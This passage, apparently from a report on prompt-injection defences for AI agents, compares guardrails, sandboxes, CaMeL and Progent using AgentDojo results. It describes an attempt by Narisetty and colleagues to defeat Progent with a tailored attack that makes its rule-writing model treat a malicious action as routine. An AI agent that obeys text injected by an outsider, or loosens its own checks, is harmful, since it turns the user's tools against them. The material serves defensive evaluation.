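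| Measure | What it limits | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | Which attacks reach the model or its tools | Unfamiliar or disguised attacks | False alarms |
| Fewer permissions | What a hijacked agent can do | Misuse of the permissions that remain | Fewer features |
| Sandbox | What an agent's code can reach | Damage to whatever is inside | Less access to useful data |
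| CaMeL | Which actions an outsider's text can cause | Misleading summaries; indirect leaks | Rebuilding the agent |

An agent with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's simulated tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. No attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded, but its developers showed that data could still leak indirectly. Progent, a simpler design that works with existing agents, checks every tool call against a set of rules. Its developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

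In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues warned that the evidence for these designs came mostly from static tests, which had also made the earlier defences look strong. They then tried to defeat Progent, whose weak point seemed to be the language model that writes its rules and can loosen them as the agent works. They wrote an attack to make this model treat a malicious action as routine, and ran the whole test three times with a small open model as the agent.

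| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded: banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded: Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded: email and calendar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks that succeeded: average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed: average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

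The tailored attack did no better than the standard one on average. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the instruction also made the agent less likely to follow it. They used a single hand-written template and describe no attempts to improve it after it failed, so this was a much weaker test than Nasr and colleagues' search. Progent's makers had earlier run their own adaptive attacks and reported success rates of 0.5% to 4.2%.

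Some of the protection may have come from the agent getting less done. On the Slack tasks, Progent more than halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed, and an agent that finishes fewer of its user's tasks will probably finish fewer of an attacker's too. The banking result is more convincing because attacks fell by nine tenths while the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building products on this kind of design, but they stress that their result doesn't prove the design is secure.

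These designs struggle most when an outsider's message has to trigger an action. If the manager asks the assistant to add any meeting requests to the calendar, the assistant can't ignore what strangers write. CaMeL can ask the manager to approve such steps, but someone who approves dozens a day will soon stop reading the approval requests. A filter could be most useful here. The office could remove the tools that send mail or mark it as read, require approval for new meetings, and filter messages before they lead to approval requests. Even a filter that missed half the attacks would halve the number that reached the manager.
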